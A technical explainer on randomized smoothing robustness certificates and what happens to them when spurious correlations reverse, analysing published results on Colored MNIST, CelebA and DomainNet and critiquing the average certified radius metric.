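# Certified robustness when spurious features change: what happens to randomized smoothing certificates under correlation shift

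## Robustness certificates and spurious features: the basics

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof, computed for one input at a time, that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of that input. Researchers developed these certificates because image classifiers can fail on changes too small for a person to notice. A second weakness, largely unrelated to small changes, is that these classifiers often learn to rely on features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data, such as the background behind an animal. They lose accuracy when those features no longer accompany it. Certificates address only the first weakness, so many of a classifier's wrong answers can have valid certificates.

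### Small perturbations and proofs against them

An attacker who knows a neural network can usually compute a slight change to the pixel values of a correctly labeled photograph that flips the label but leaves the picture looking the same to a person. This change is called an adversarial perturbation. In the work that follows, its size is usually measured by the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. All images within distance r of an image x form the ℓ2 ball of radius r around x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 steps of brightness (its full range), 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1000 pixels by 8 steps each.

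Defenses come in two kinds. An empirical defense makes known attacks fail. The most successful one in 2019 was adversarial training, in which the developer searches for adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed, and later attacks broke many published defenses.

A certified defense replaces the search with a proof. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) state the guarantee this way: if the certificate accepts x at radius r, the classifier returns the same label everywhere in the ball of radius r around x. The certificate is sound but not complete. If a method fails to certify an input, an adversarial example may exist nearby, or the proof technique may have been too weak to rule one out.

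One way to get such a proof is to build the network so that its output cannot change quickly as the input moves. Suppose a two-class network computes a score f(x) whose sign decides the label, and the score changes by at most K per unit of distance the input moves (K is a Lipschitz bound). Then the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. These certificates hold with certainty, but they restrict the architecture, and for years they worked only on small networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has since scaled the approach to models with one to two billion parameters.

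Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, but it requires many evaluations per input, and its certificates have a small probability of being wrong. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes it as the state of the art in certification because it scales to large networks and does not restrict their design.

### The smoothing theorem

Smoothing starts from an ordinary trained model, the base classifier f, and a chosen noise level σ. To classify an image x, it adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, records the label that f returns, and repeats with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. The noise is much larger than the perturbations in question, so one can picture it as drowning them out.

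Earlier authors had already proved guarantees for this construction, but loose ones. Cohen and colleagues found the exact one in 2019. Let pA be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to the most frequent class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability of about 0.9. The guarantee still holds if a lower bound replaces pA and an upper bound replaces pB. In practice, these bounds are needed because nobody can compute the probabilities exactly for a neural network.

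The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centered at x, and perturbing the input by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. All we know about f is that it returns A on a share pA of the original cloud. From this, the proof finds the smallest share of the moved cloud on which f could return A.

To make the share as small as possible, a malicious designer would assign A to the points that are common in the original cloud and rare in the moved one. The ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst region consists of everything on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. In other words, the worst case is a half-space. Its boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x, and the share of the moved cloud that still lands on A's side is

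Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With two classes pB equals 1 − pA, so Φ⁻¹(pB) equals −Φ⁻¹(pA), and the general formula reduces to the same radius.

For example, with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. Under a perturbation of length 0.2, even the worst-case base classifier would still answer A on about 68% of noisy copies. The share of A answers falls to one half at length 0.32, where the guarantee ends.

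Nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f, because a base classifier with the half-space's flat boundary is consistent with the measured pA and pB and changes its answer just beyond R. For a linear two-class model, the certified radius therefore equals the true distance to the decision boundary, though for a neural network the true distance may be larger.

The probabilities must refer to all the noisy copies drawn, a condition that is easy to violate by accident. Some systems discard copies on which the model is unsure before counting votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine copies in ten. If one label wins nine tenths of the remaining votes, the reported probability is 0.9, but the probability over all copies, which the proof requires, may be only 0.09. A radius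 computed from 0.9 can then extend past a decision boundary.

### CERTIFY, step by step

Cohen and colleagues turned the theorem into a sampling procedure, CERTIFY, and ran it with settings that later work adopted as standard. For one image, the procedure works as follows.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on each and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw n = 100,000 fresh copies and count how many the base classifier assigns to the candidate.
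3. Compute from this count a lower confidence bound on pA, so that the bound exceeds the true pA with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two samples must be separate. If the same draws both picked the winner and measured its share, a class that won by luck would get an inflated estimate. In the earlier example, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.897, so sampling reduces the radius at σ = 0.25 only slightly, from 0.320 to 0.316. Sampling also makes the guarantee probabilistic, with a chance of up to 0.1% for each input that CERTIFY returns a radius that is too large.

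In step 4, CERTIFY treats all the remaining probability as if it belonged to a single rival class instead of estimating pB. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares the resulting radius with the one that uses both probabilities. The two radii are equal when there are two classes, but with many classes CERTIFY can abstain on an input that the full formula would certify. For example, if pA is 0.45 and the runner-up has probability 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.09 at σ = 0.25, while CERTIFY abstains. Abstentions therefore include both inputs near a decision boundary and inputs on which the vote is merely spread across many classes.

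The sample size n also limits every radius. The radius is largest when all 100,000 copies receive the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, this would happen with probability p^n, so the lower bound is the value of p at which p^n = α. That value is α^(1/n), here about 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹ of it is about 3.81. No input can therefore get a radius above about 3.81σ, which is 0.457 at σ = 0.12 and 0.953 at σ = 0.25. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

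The sampling budget sets this ceiling, which applies even to a classifier that returns one label everywhere and so has an infinite true radius. In published tables, a model smoothed at σ = 0.12 must therefore have zero certified accuracy at radius 0.5, however good it is.

### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

The usual score is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test examples that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The score never rises as r grows, and it drops to zero at the ceiling on the certified radius.

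The choice of noise level σ involves a trade-off between radius and accuracy. A larger σ raises the ceiling on the certified radius and increases the radius for any given pA, but it also destroys detail in the image, so pA falls and errors increase. Cohen and colleagues ran the original experiments in 2019 on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, where no other certified defense worked at the time. With σ = 0.25, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. At radius 3.0, their best certified accuracy was 12%, with σ = 1.00. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 also reduced the accuracy without any radius requirement from 67% to 44%.

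Much of the later progress came from better base classifiers, including ones that first clean the noisy image with a diffusion model. The trade-off persisted because the standard method uses one σ for all inputs. Earlier attempts to choose σ separately for each input had to store past test inputs, allowed σ to vary only a little, or tended to set it too high. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proposes using two smoothed models to avoid these limits. The first picks a noise level for the image and certifies that this choice stays constant within some radius of the image. The second classifies the image using that noise level, and the smaller of the two models' radii is the final certificate. On ImageNet, this gave relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over earlier methods at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Certification still takes a lot of computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues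 count 2,000 model runs per image for ordinary smoothing, at a looser error probability of 0.05.

In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) split the certified error, which is the share of examples that don't count toward certified accuracy, into two parts. The classification error is the share of examples that the classifier labels wrongly, and the robustness error is the share that it labels correctly but with a radius below r. The split matters when certified accuracy drops on new data, because a rise in either error can cause the drop and the two have different remedies.

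Zhai and colleagues also reported each model's average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test set, with wrongly classified examples counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r. ACR is a convenient summary, but it can be misleading. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach an arbitrarily large ACR if the sample is large enough.

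The effect already appears at the standard budget. On a test set with two equally frequent classes, the constant classifier is right on half the examples and gets the maximum radius on each, so its ACR is about 1.9σ. A classifier that is right on every example with pA = 0.9 gets only about 1.26σ. This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, so raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy example adds as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues want the field to drop the metric. If ACR is still used, it needs to be reported with plain accuracy, especially for a classifier that may be very stable on one part of the data and wrong on the rest.

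### Spurious features, groups and two kinds of shift

In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues that his trainer unknowingly gave through posture. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) uses the horse to illustrate a common failure of machine learning. In the survey's everyday example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a classifier can score well on them by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow in the desert.

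The animal's shape is a core feature, which means its relation to the label stays the same in every domain. A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The grass is a spurious feature, which means it predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label can change. The survey cites a higher-stakes example, in which pneumonia classifiers relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease. The tokens differed from hospital to hospital.

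To measure the problem, researchers sort examples into groups that each share one label and one value of the spurious feature. If the task is to tell cows from camels, and every photograph has either grass or sand in the background, there are four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the aligned examples, whose background suggests the right label. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the conflicting ones. An average over a test set with few conflicting examples barely reflects performance on them, so many studies also report the error on the worst group.

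A network may learn the grass even when the cow is in plain view, partly because of the training objective and partly because training favors simple features. Standard training, known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over the training examples, so if the background matches the label in nine of ten examples, the conflicting tenth has little weight. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) traces the preference for simple features in linear classifiers. With little or no regularization, training ends up near the linear rule that separates the training data with the widest margin, which favors directions in which the data vary strongly. The classifier therefore uses a large-scale spurious feature, like a background that fills most of the picture, even where a smaller-scale core feature would be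 more dependable.

Test data can differ from training data in two separate ways. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) formalized the distinction, and the review of benchmarks in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still describes it as particularly useful. Diversity shift introduces kinds of input that the training data lacked, such as a new drawing style. Correlation shift keeps the same kinds of input but changes how often the spurious feature agrees with the label.

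For the formal version, write p for probabilities in training and q for probabilities at test time, and let z run over the values of features that do not determine the label. Diversity shift is half the sum of |p(z) − q(z)| over the values that occur in only one of the two data sets. Correlation shift covers the values that occur in both:

correlation shift = ½ · Σ over z of √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ over y of |p(y given z) − q(y given z)|.

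Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. The square root gives little weight to values that rarely occur.

In the cows and camels example, both animals and both backgrounds are equally frequent. The background agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test time. For each background, the probability of each animal therefore changes by 0.8, which gives 1.6 over the two animals. Multiplying by the weight √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 gives 0.8 per background. The two backgrounds add up to 1.6, and the correlation shift is half of that, 0.8. The diversity shift is zero because the same backgrounds appear in training and at test time. If every test photograph showed snow instead, the diversity shift would be 1 and the correlation shift would be zero.

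Real datasets don't label z, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples and computed both quantities on the features it learned. One kind of shift dominated most of the benchmarks they examined. PACS, which mixes photographs with drawings and paintings, and Camelyon17, which contains tissue images from several hospitals, show mainly diversity shift. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, shows correlation shift. The distinction matters in practice because most of the special training methods they compared beat standard training on at most one of the two kinds of benchmark. A method's success on PACS is therefore little evidence of how it will behave when a correlation reverses.

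### Constant answers and correct answers

A smoothing certificate depends on the base classifier, the noise level and the input. Neither the theorem nor CERTIFY uses the distribution the input came from, so a correlation shift cannot invalidate a certified radius. A radius computed for a cow on a beach is as valid as one computed for a cow in a meadow.

Some certificates that require less computation lack this independence. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the computationally intensive procedure with a test that needs only one run of the model, and they tune it on a sample of unlabeled images. The test's error rate is guaranteed only on average over future inputs that resemble the sample, not for any particular input or subgroup. If conflicting examples are rare in the sample but common later, the assumption behind the guarantee fails.

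The ordinary certificate guarantees that the prediction stays constant within the certified radius of an input. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that it bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, regardless of which label is correct. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives the same class a probability of 0.75 at every input. Every point then gets a certificate with a radius of about 0.67σ, even though the classifier is useless.

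Ordinary models show the same effect in a milder form. In the ImageNet test that Zargarbashi and colleagues report, smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified 70.06% of the images at radius 0.14, but certified accuracy was 56.08%. About 14% of the images were therefore certified with the wrong label. Their certificates guarantee that no perturbation within the radius can correct the answer. Distribution certificates are a different kind of guarantee that covers accuracy itself over a whole set of possible test distributions.

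A correlation shift can change only the share of aligned examples, leaving the photographs within each group the same and cows and camels equally frequent. Each group then keeps its accuracy and radii, but the overall certified accuracy can change because it is an average weighted by the groups' shares. For example, a classifier that uses only the background might have a radius of 0.5 on every photograph. If the share of aligned examples falls from 90% to 10%, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 also falls from 90% to 10%. The radii are unchanged, so the entire drop comes from misclassifying more photographs.

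A classifier that uses both background and shape is harder to judge. In an image of a camel on grass, the two features suggest different labels. The classifier may still answer correctly, but it will misclassify more of the noisy copies, which lowers pA and shrinks the certified radius. Part of the drop in certified accuracy then comes from reduced stability.

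## Colored MNIST: smoothed classifiers when color and label trade places

Colored MNIST replaces the cows and meadows of the earlier example with digits and colors, and its creators set every correlation by hand. It adds color to MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, so that color predicts the label well in training and badly at test time. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset to test a way of training classifiers to ignore such features. Researchers later ran smoothed classifiers on it, and most of the answers were wrong. In the clearest case, the few correct answers still had nearly the largest radius that CERTIFY can return.

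### How the data set is made

Arjovsky and colleagues make each example in three steps.

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the label that the classifier has to predict.
3. Pick the color that matches the final label (green for 0, red for 1), then switch it with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain.

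Color agrees with the label on 80% and 90% of the images in the two training domains, but on only 10% of the test images. A classifier that uses only color averages 85% accuracy over the two training domains and 10% at test time. One that uses only shape can score 75% in all three domains, because the labels flip at the same rate in each.

The flips make color the better predictor in training. Without them, shape would be right every time and color only 85% of the time, so training a classifier to make few errors would favor shape.

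Combining the two features doesn't help either. Suppose the color of a training image suggests label 1 and its shape suggests label 0. The odds of label 1 against label 0 are 0.85 × 0.25 to 0.15 × 0.75, or 0.2125 to 0.1125. The color is therefore right about 65% of the time when the two disagree, so the most accurate rule for the training data is to follow the color on every image. A network that learned the training distribution perfectly would score 10% at test time, so better optimization or more data of the same kind would not prevent the failure.

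In the original experiment, standard training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. The excess over 85% must come from memorizing individual training images, and the excess over 10% shows that the network sometimes predicted from shape when shape and color disagreed. A network trained on grayscale images reached 73.0% in the test domain, close to the limit of 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, which adds an invariance penalty, reached 66.9%.

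The correlation shift between the pooled training data and the test data is 0.75 by the formula from *OoD-Bench*, and the diversity shift is zero.

### Variants

The name Colored MNIST now covers a family of data sets, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

A common variant uses one training domain instead of two. In *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), color agrees with the label on 80% of the training images, and the test set reverses the relation. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) also train on one set with 80% agreement, keep the 25% label flips, and test at 10% agreement. Invariance penalties require more than one domain, so methods for this version usually rely on groups. Standard training scored 12.9% on average and 3.4% on the worst group.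 Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group and requires a group label for each training image, scored 73.1% on the worst group.

Jo and colleagues also made a harder version, Shifted CMNIST, in which the red images with label 1 appear upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees at test time. The rotation adds a diversity shift to the correlation shift. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell to 65.9%. The accuracy of an extension of Group DRO that also allows for changes within each group fell less, from 73.6% to 71.8%.

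Other variants tie color to the label more tightly. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) uses two colors per label. In one version, each label has a single fixed color within each domain. In another, both training domains contain all the colors, but the mix for each label is 60:40 in one domain and 40:60 in the other. The method of Arjovsky and colleagues did no better than standard training on either version, although a grayscale baseline worked perfectly. One possible reason is that, if the two labels share no color, color identifies the label without error in every domain, so comparing domains cannot reveal that color is spurious.

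Ten-color versions keep the ten digits as separate classes and pair each with its own color. Random guessing then scores 10% instead of 50%, and a misleading color can point to any of nine wrong classes. In smoothing, the votes can also spread over many classes, which can make CERTIFY abstain.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes versions of Colored MNIST in which color keeps a fixed relation to the label and the digit's relation changes. A failure of the invariance penalty was clearest in these versions. Shape is the core feature of the original Colored MNIST only because the data set's makers designed it that way.

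### What such an artificial benchmark can show

Colored MNIST's artificial construction makes scores easy to interpret. A test accuracy near 10% means the classifier predicts from color, and one near 75% means it predicts from shape. Natural photographs rarely have such reference points. Researchers have also used the data set for distribution certificates, partly because they can set the size of the shift exactly.

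Success on Colored MNIST is much weaker evidence than failure. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) points out that each image contains only the digit's shape and one of two colors. Converting the image to grayscale therefore removes the spurious feature completely and leaves the core feature intact. No comparable filter exists for the background of a photograph or the marks a hospital's equipment leaves on an X-ray.

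Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching feature distributions within each label across domains could in principle solve the task as well as their method does, because the digit shapes and label frequencies happen to be the same in all three domains. The matching approach would fail if one domain had more sevens than another.

The construction also guarantees that a core feature exists. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) describe a medical case where this assumption fails. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, the same lungs can get different labels. In general, no feature of the X-ray then has a fixed relation to the label, so a method that searches for such a feature will not find one.

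### The distance from red to green

Every image has a red and a green channel, and the digit appears in only one of them. To turn a red digit into its green copy, one has to lower each red pixel from its brightness x to zero and raise the same pixel in the green channel from zero to x. Each pixel adds x² to the squared distance twice, so

distance = √(2 · Σx²),

where the sum runs over all pixels. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the average of x² over MNIST is about 0.112. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, the distance is √(2 × 784 × 0.112), or about 13. The network in the original experiment used images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, for which the distance is about 6.6.

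The recolored copy is between 7 and 29 times as far away as CERTIFY's largest radius (0.457 at σ = 0.12 and 0.953 at σ = 0.25), depending on the noise level and the image size. Increasing the largest radius to 6.6 would require σ of at least 1.7, which is a lot of noise for pixels that range from 0 to 1.

If a classifier that follows color gives a red digit and its green copy different labels, the balls certified around the two images cannot overlap, so their radii can't add up to more than the distance between the images. No valid certificate around either image can therefore include the other, even with more samples or a better proof.

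A classifier that follows color can also have large radii by the standards of these experiments. For example, a simple color detector could add up the red values, subtract the green values and answer according to the sign. This detector is linear, so its certified radius equals its true distance to the decision boundary, apart from the limits of sampling. The average brightness of an MNIST pixel is about 0.131, so a typical red digit at 14 × 14 pixels has a total of 196 × 0.131, or about 25.6. Moving the image by one unit of distance changes this total by at most √392, or about 19.8. The boundary is about 1.3 away at this size and about 2.6 away at 28 × 28 pixels.

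Both distances exceed 0.953. At σ = 0.25, this detector classifies practically every noisy copy of a typical digit the same way, so CERTIFY returns its maximum radius whether or not the color agrees with the label.

### Four smoothing methods on three reversed data sets

In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained smoothed classifiers on Colored MNIST and on two sets of more natural images, CelebA and DomainNet, then certified them on test sets with the correlation reversed. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task is to tell whether the person is smiling. DomainNet contains pictures of everyday objects in six styles. Qiao and colleagues kept two, clip art and sketches, and grouped the objects into animals and vehicles.

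| Data set | Label | Spurious feature | Aligned share in the training domains | Aligned share at test time | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green | 80% and 90% | 10% | 10,000 |
| CelebA | Smiling or not | Blond or not | 90% and 80% | 10% | 4,000 |
| DomainNet | Animal or vehicle | Clip art or sketch | 90% and 80% | 10% | 200 |

In the CelebA training data, most smiling people are not blond, and most people who aren't smiling are blond. In the DomainNet training data, most animals are clip art and most vehicles are sketches. DomainNet is usually used to test how models handle a new drawing style, but here both styles appear in training and at test time, so the intended change is again a correlation shift.

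The four baseline methods all use randomized smoothing and differ in how they train the base classifier. Gaussian is the plain method of Cohen and colleagues, which trains on noisy images. MACER adds a training term that directly increases an approximation of the certified radius. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples aimed at the smoothed classifier. Consistency penalizes the model when its prediction on one noisy copy differs from its average prediction over several noisy copies of the same image. Unlike the paper's own method, GLEAN, none of them is designed to separate core features from spurious ones.

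Qiao and colleagues expect a changed correlation to lower ACR both by making answers wrong and by shrinking the radii of answers that stay right. The published tables don't separate these effects, but a division does, because

ACR = accuracy × mean radius of the correctly classified examples.

Accuracy here means certified accuracy at radius zero. The last two columns below give the mean radius given by this formula and that radius as a share of the maximum CERTIFY can return. A dash marks a radius above that maximum. The other columns give the results for Colored MNIST.

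| σ | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.20 | Certified at 0.40 | Certified at 0.90 | ACR | Mean radius if correct | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Gaussian | 18.1% | 9.0% | 7.3% | – | 0.0458 | 0.25 | 55% |
| 0.12 | MACER | 23.6% | 10.1% | 4.1% | – | 0.0482 | 0.20 | 45% |
| 0.12 | SmoothAdv | 27.2% | 10.5% | 3.6% | – | 0.0518 | 0.19 | 42% |
| 0.12 | Consistency | 12.1% | 10.6% | 10.3% | – | 0.0488 | 0.40 | 88% |
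| 0.25 | Gaussian | 11.7% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 5.6% | 0.0744 | 0.64 | 67% |
| 0.25 | MACER | 11.2% | 10.6% | 10.2% | 5.2% | 0.0833 | 0.74 | 78% |
| 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 17.7% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 0.7% | 0.0727 | 0.41 | 43% |
| 0.25 | Consistency | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.5% | 10.1% | 0.0997 | 0.93 | 98% |

Consistency at σ = 0.25 behaves almost exactly like the simple color detector. It is right on 10.7% of the test images, close to the 10% whose color agrees with the label, and nearly all of these have the maximum radius. Its predictions are still stable, but most are now wrong. If the model treats each group the same way in the training domains, its accuracy there would be about 85% and its ACR about 0.79, so the shift would have cut both by a factor of about eight.

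The other methods' certified radii also shrink. SmoothAdv at σ = 0.12 classifies 27.2% of the test images correctly. Only 10% are aligned, so at least 17.2% of the test images must be conflicting ones on which the classifier followed shape rather than color. Certified accuracy falls to 10.5% at radius 0.20, as one would expect if the two features nearly balance on many images and a little noise changes the vote.

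A low mean radius can therefore result from classifying more images correctly. Consistency has a high mean partly because it classifies almost none of the conflicting images correctly, while SmoothAdv has a low one partly because it classifies some of them correctly but with small radii.

That can't be the whole explanation, because some aligned images also lack large radii. At σ = 0.12, SmoothAdv certifies only 3.6% of the test images at radius 0.40. Even if all of these were aligned, at least 6.4% of the test set would be aligned images that the model gets wrong or certifies only at a smaller radius. For plain Gaussian training, the same calculation gives at least 2.7%. Label flips could account for part of this. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, shape indicates the wrong label on a quarter of the aligned images, so shape and color conflict there too.

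ACR does not show any of this. At σ = 0.12, a perfect color detector would have an ACR of 0.1 × 0.457, or 0.046. All four methods are between 0.046 and 0.052, although their accuracies range from 12.1% to 27.2%. At σ = 0.25, Consistency has the highest ACR and the lowest accuracy. Qiao and colleagues prefer ACR for comparing models because it averages over all radii, but the model that depends most on color would rank first by ACR.

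Even a classifier that gives every image the same label would beat all the baselines, with an ACR of 0.229 at σ = 0.12 and 0.477 at σ = 0.25.

### Smiles and drawing styles

The baselines do better on the other two data sets, but they still score well below the 50% that guessing would give.

| Data set | σ | Method | Accuracy | Certified at 0.20 | Certified at 0.40 | ACR | Mean radius if correct | Share of maximum |
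|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.12 | Gaussian | 31% | 28% | 22% | 0.1218 | 0.39 | 86% |
| CelebA | 0.12 | MACER | 21% | 10% | 7% | 0.0530 | 0.25 | 55% |
| CelebA | 0.12 | SmoothAdv | 25% | 14% | 9% | 0.0623 | 0.25 | 54% |
| CelebA | 0.12 | Consistency | 24% | 22% | 20% | 0.0989 | 0.41 | 90% |
| CelebA | 0.25 | Gaussian | 32% | 28% | 24% | 0.1999 | 0.62 | 66% |
| CelebA | 0.25 | MACER | 23% | 20% | 15% | 0.1337 | 0.58 | 61% |
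| CelebA | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 29% | 18% | 9% | 0.1085 | 0.37 | 39% |
| CelebA | 0.25 | Consistency | 24% | 22% | 20% | 0.1923 | 0.80 | 84% |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | Gaussian | 33% | 28% | 22% | 0.1223 | 0.37 | 81% |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | MACER | 28% | 28% | 27% | 0.1272 | 0.45 | 99% |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | SmoothAdv | 27% | 25% | 20% | 0.1097 | 0.41 | 89% |
| DomainNet | 0.12 | Consistency | 27% | 27% | 27% | 0.1234 | 0.46 | 100% |
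| DomainNet | 0.25 | Gaussian | 32% | 27% | 24% | 0.2108 | 0.66 | 69% |
| DomainNet | 0.25 | MACER | 27% | 27% | 26% | 0.2440 | 0.90 | 95% |
| DomainNet | 0.25 | SmoothAdv | 33% | 25% | 20% | 0.1816 | 0.55 | 58% |
| DomainNet | 0.25 | Consistency | 26% | 26% | 25% | 0.2413 | 0.93 | 97% |

A classifier that relied only on hair color or drawing style would score 10%. These models score between 21% and 33%, so they must also use something else. This is plausible because hair color and drawing style are harder to read from an image than the color of a digit.

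Methods differ in how much of their ACR shortfall comes from lower accuracy and how much from smaller radii. On DomainNet, the correct answers of MACER and Consistency have at least 95% of the maximum radius at both noise levels, so wrong answers account for nearly all of their shortfall. On CelebA at σ = 0.12, MACER has less than half the ACR of plain Gaussian training because its accuracy and mean radius are each about a third lower.

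SmoothAdv on CelebA at σ = 0.25 has the largest loss of radius in the table. Its accuracy of 29% is second only to Gaussian training's, but its correct answers average only 39% of the maximum radius. Short radii would be expected if the correct answers include many conflicting images, as on Colored MNIST. Checking this would require results for each group, and the published tables contain only totals.

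Qiao and colleagues themselves criticize baselines that stay equally robust at all radii but with consistently low accuracy, calling them "somewhat meaningless". This criticism fits the DomainNet rows well and is also a good argument against ranking those rows by ACR.

### How much the comparison can support

The paper's main evidence is that, at σ = 0.25, Qiao and colleagues report 72.03% accuracy and an ACR of 0.37 on plain MNIST, but 21.01% and 0.07 on Colored MNIST. These results come from two models trained on different data. Measuring the effect of the shift would require certifying a single model on fresh images from its training domains and again on the test domain. The paper's tables don't include this comparison, so they give the Colored MNIST model's accuracy and ACR after the shift, but not how much radius it lost.

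The 21.01% is also hard to reconcile with the later table for σ = 0.25, where plain Gaussian training has an accuracy of 11.7% and an ACR of 0.0744, which rounds to the same 0.07. The conclusion about stability depends on which accuracy goes with the ACR. On plain MNIST, the mean radius of the correct answers is 0.37/0.7203, or about 0.51. On Colored MNIST, it falls to about 0.33 if accuracy is 21.01% but rises to about 0.64 if accuracy is 11.7%. The higher accuracy may be that of the base classifier without smoothing, in which case it doesn't belong in the formula. Qiao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

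It is also unclear whether they kept the 25% label flips, which their description of the data doesn't mention. The accuracy of 72.03% on plain MNIST suggests that they did. Even a small network should score far above 90% at telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when the labels are clean, but the limit is 75% when a quarter of them are flipped. The poor results on Colored MNIST also suggest that the flips were kept, because without them shape would have been a more reliable feature than color in training.

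The published group sizes fit this conclusion only if "small digits" refers to the final label, after flipping, rather than to the digit shown. They list 10,000 green and 2,500 red images of small digits in the first training domain, which is exactly 80% and 20%. In the original procedure, color follows the flipped label, so only about 65% of the images that actually show a small digit would be green.

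The results for CelebA and DomainNet are less precise than they look. All the certified accuracies are whole percentages, although CelebA has 4,000 test images. Either Qiao and colleagues rounded the numbers or they certified a subset of about 100 images. With 100 images, a score near 30% has a standard error of almost five percentage points, which is too large to distinguish most of the baselines from one another. They omit the variance because, they say, it is far smaller than the gaps between methods. That may be true of the large gaps between GLEAN and the baselines, but some baselines are only one or two points apart.

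None of these problems affects the main finding about Consistency on Colored MNIST. Its accuracy and ACR come from the same table row, and its certified accuracy stays above 10% up to radius 0.90, which confirms the long radii without relying on the division.

### Certificates on wrong answers

The tables do not show how stable the wrong answers are, but for Consistency at σ = 0.25 they are probably very stable. A classifier that follows color gives a conflicting digit about the same radius as an aligned one, because it detects both colors equally well. If so, almost nine in ten test images have a large certified radius for the wrong label. Someone who used the model without knowing the true labels would see large radii on nearly every image and no sign of a problem.

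This situation is central to Cullen and colleagues' argument that certification is not yet security. Academic papers score certificates using the true labels, but the operator of a deployed system doesn't have those labels and can't tell from a certificate whether an attacker has already changed the image. Cullen and colleagues warn that users who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections, turning certification into "security theater".

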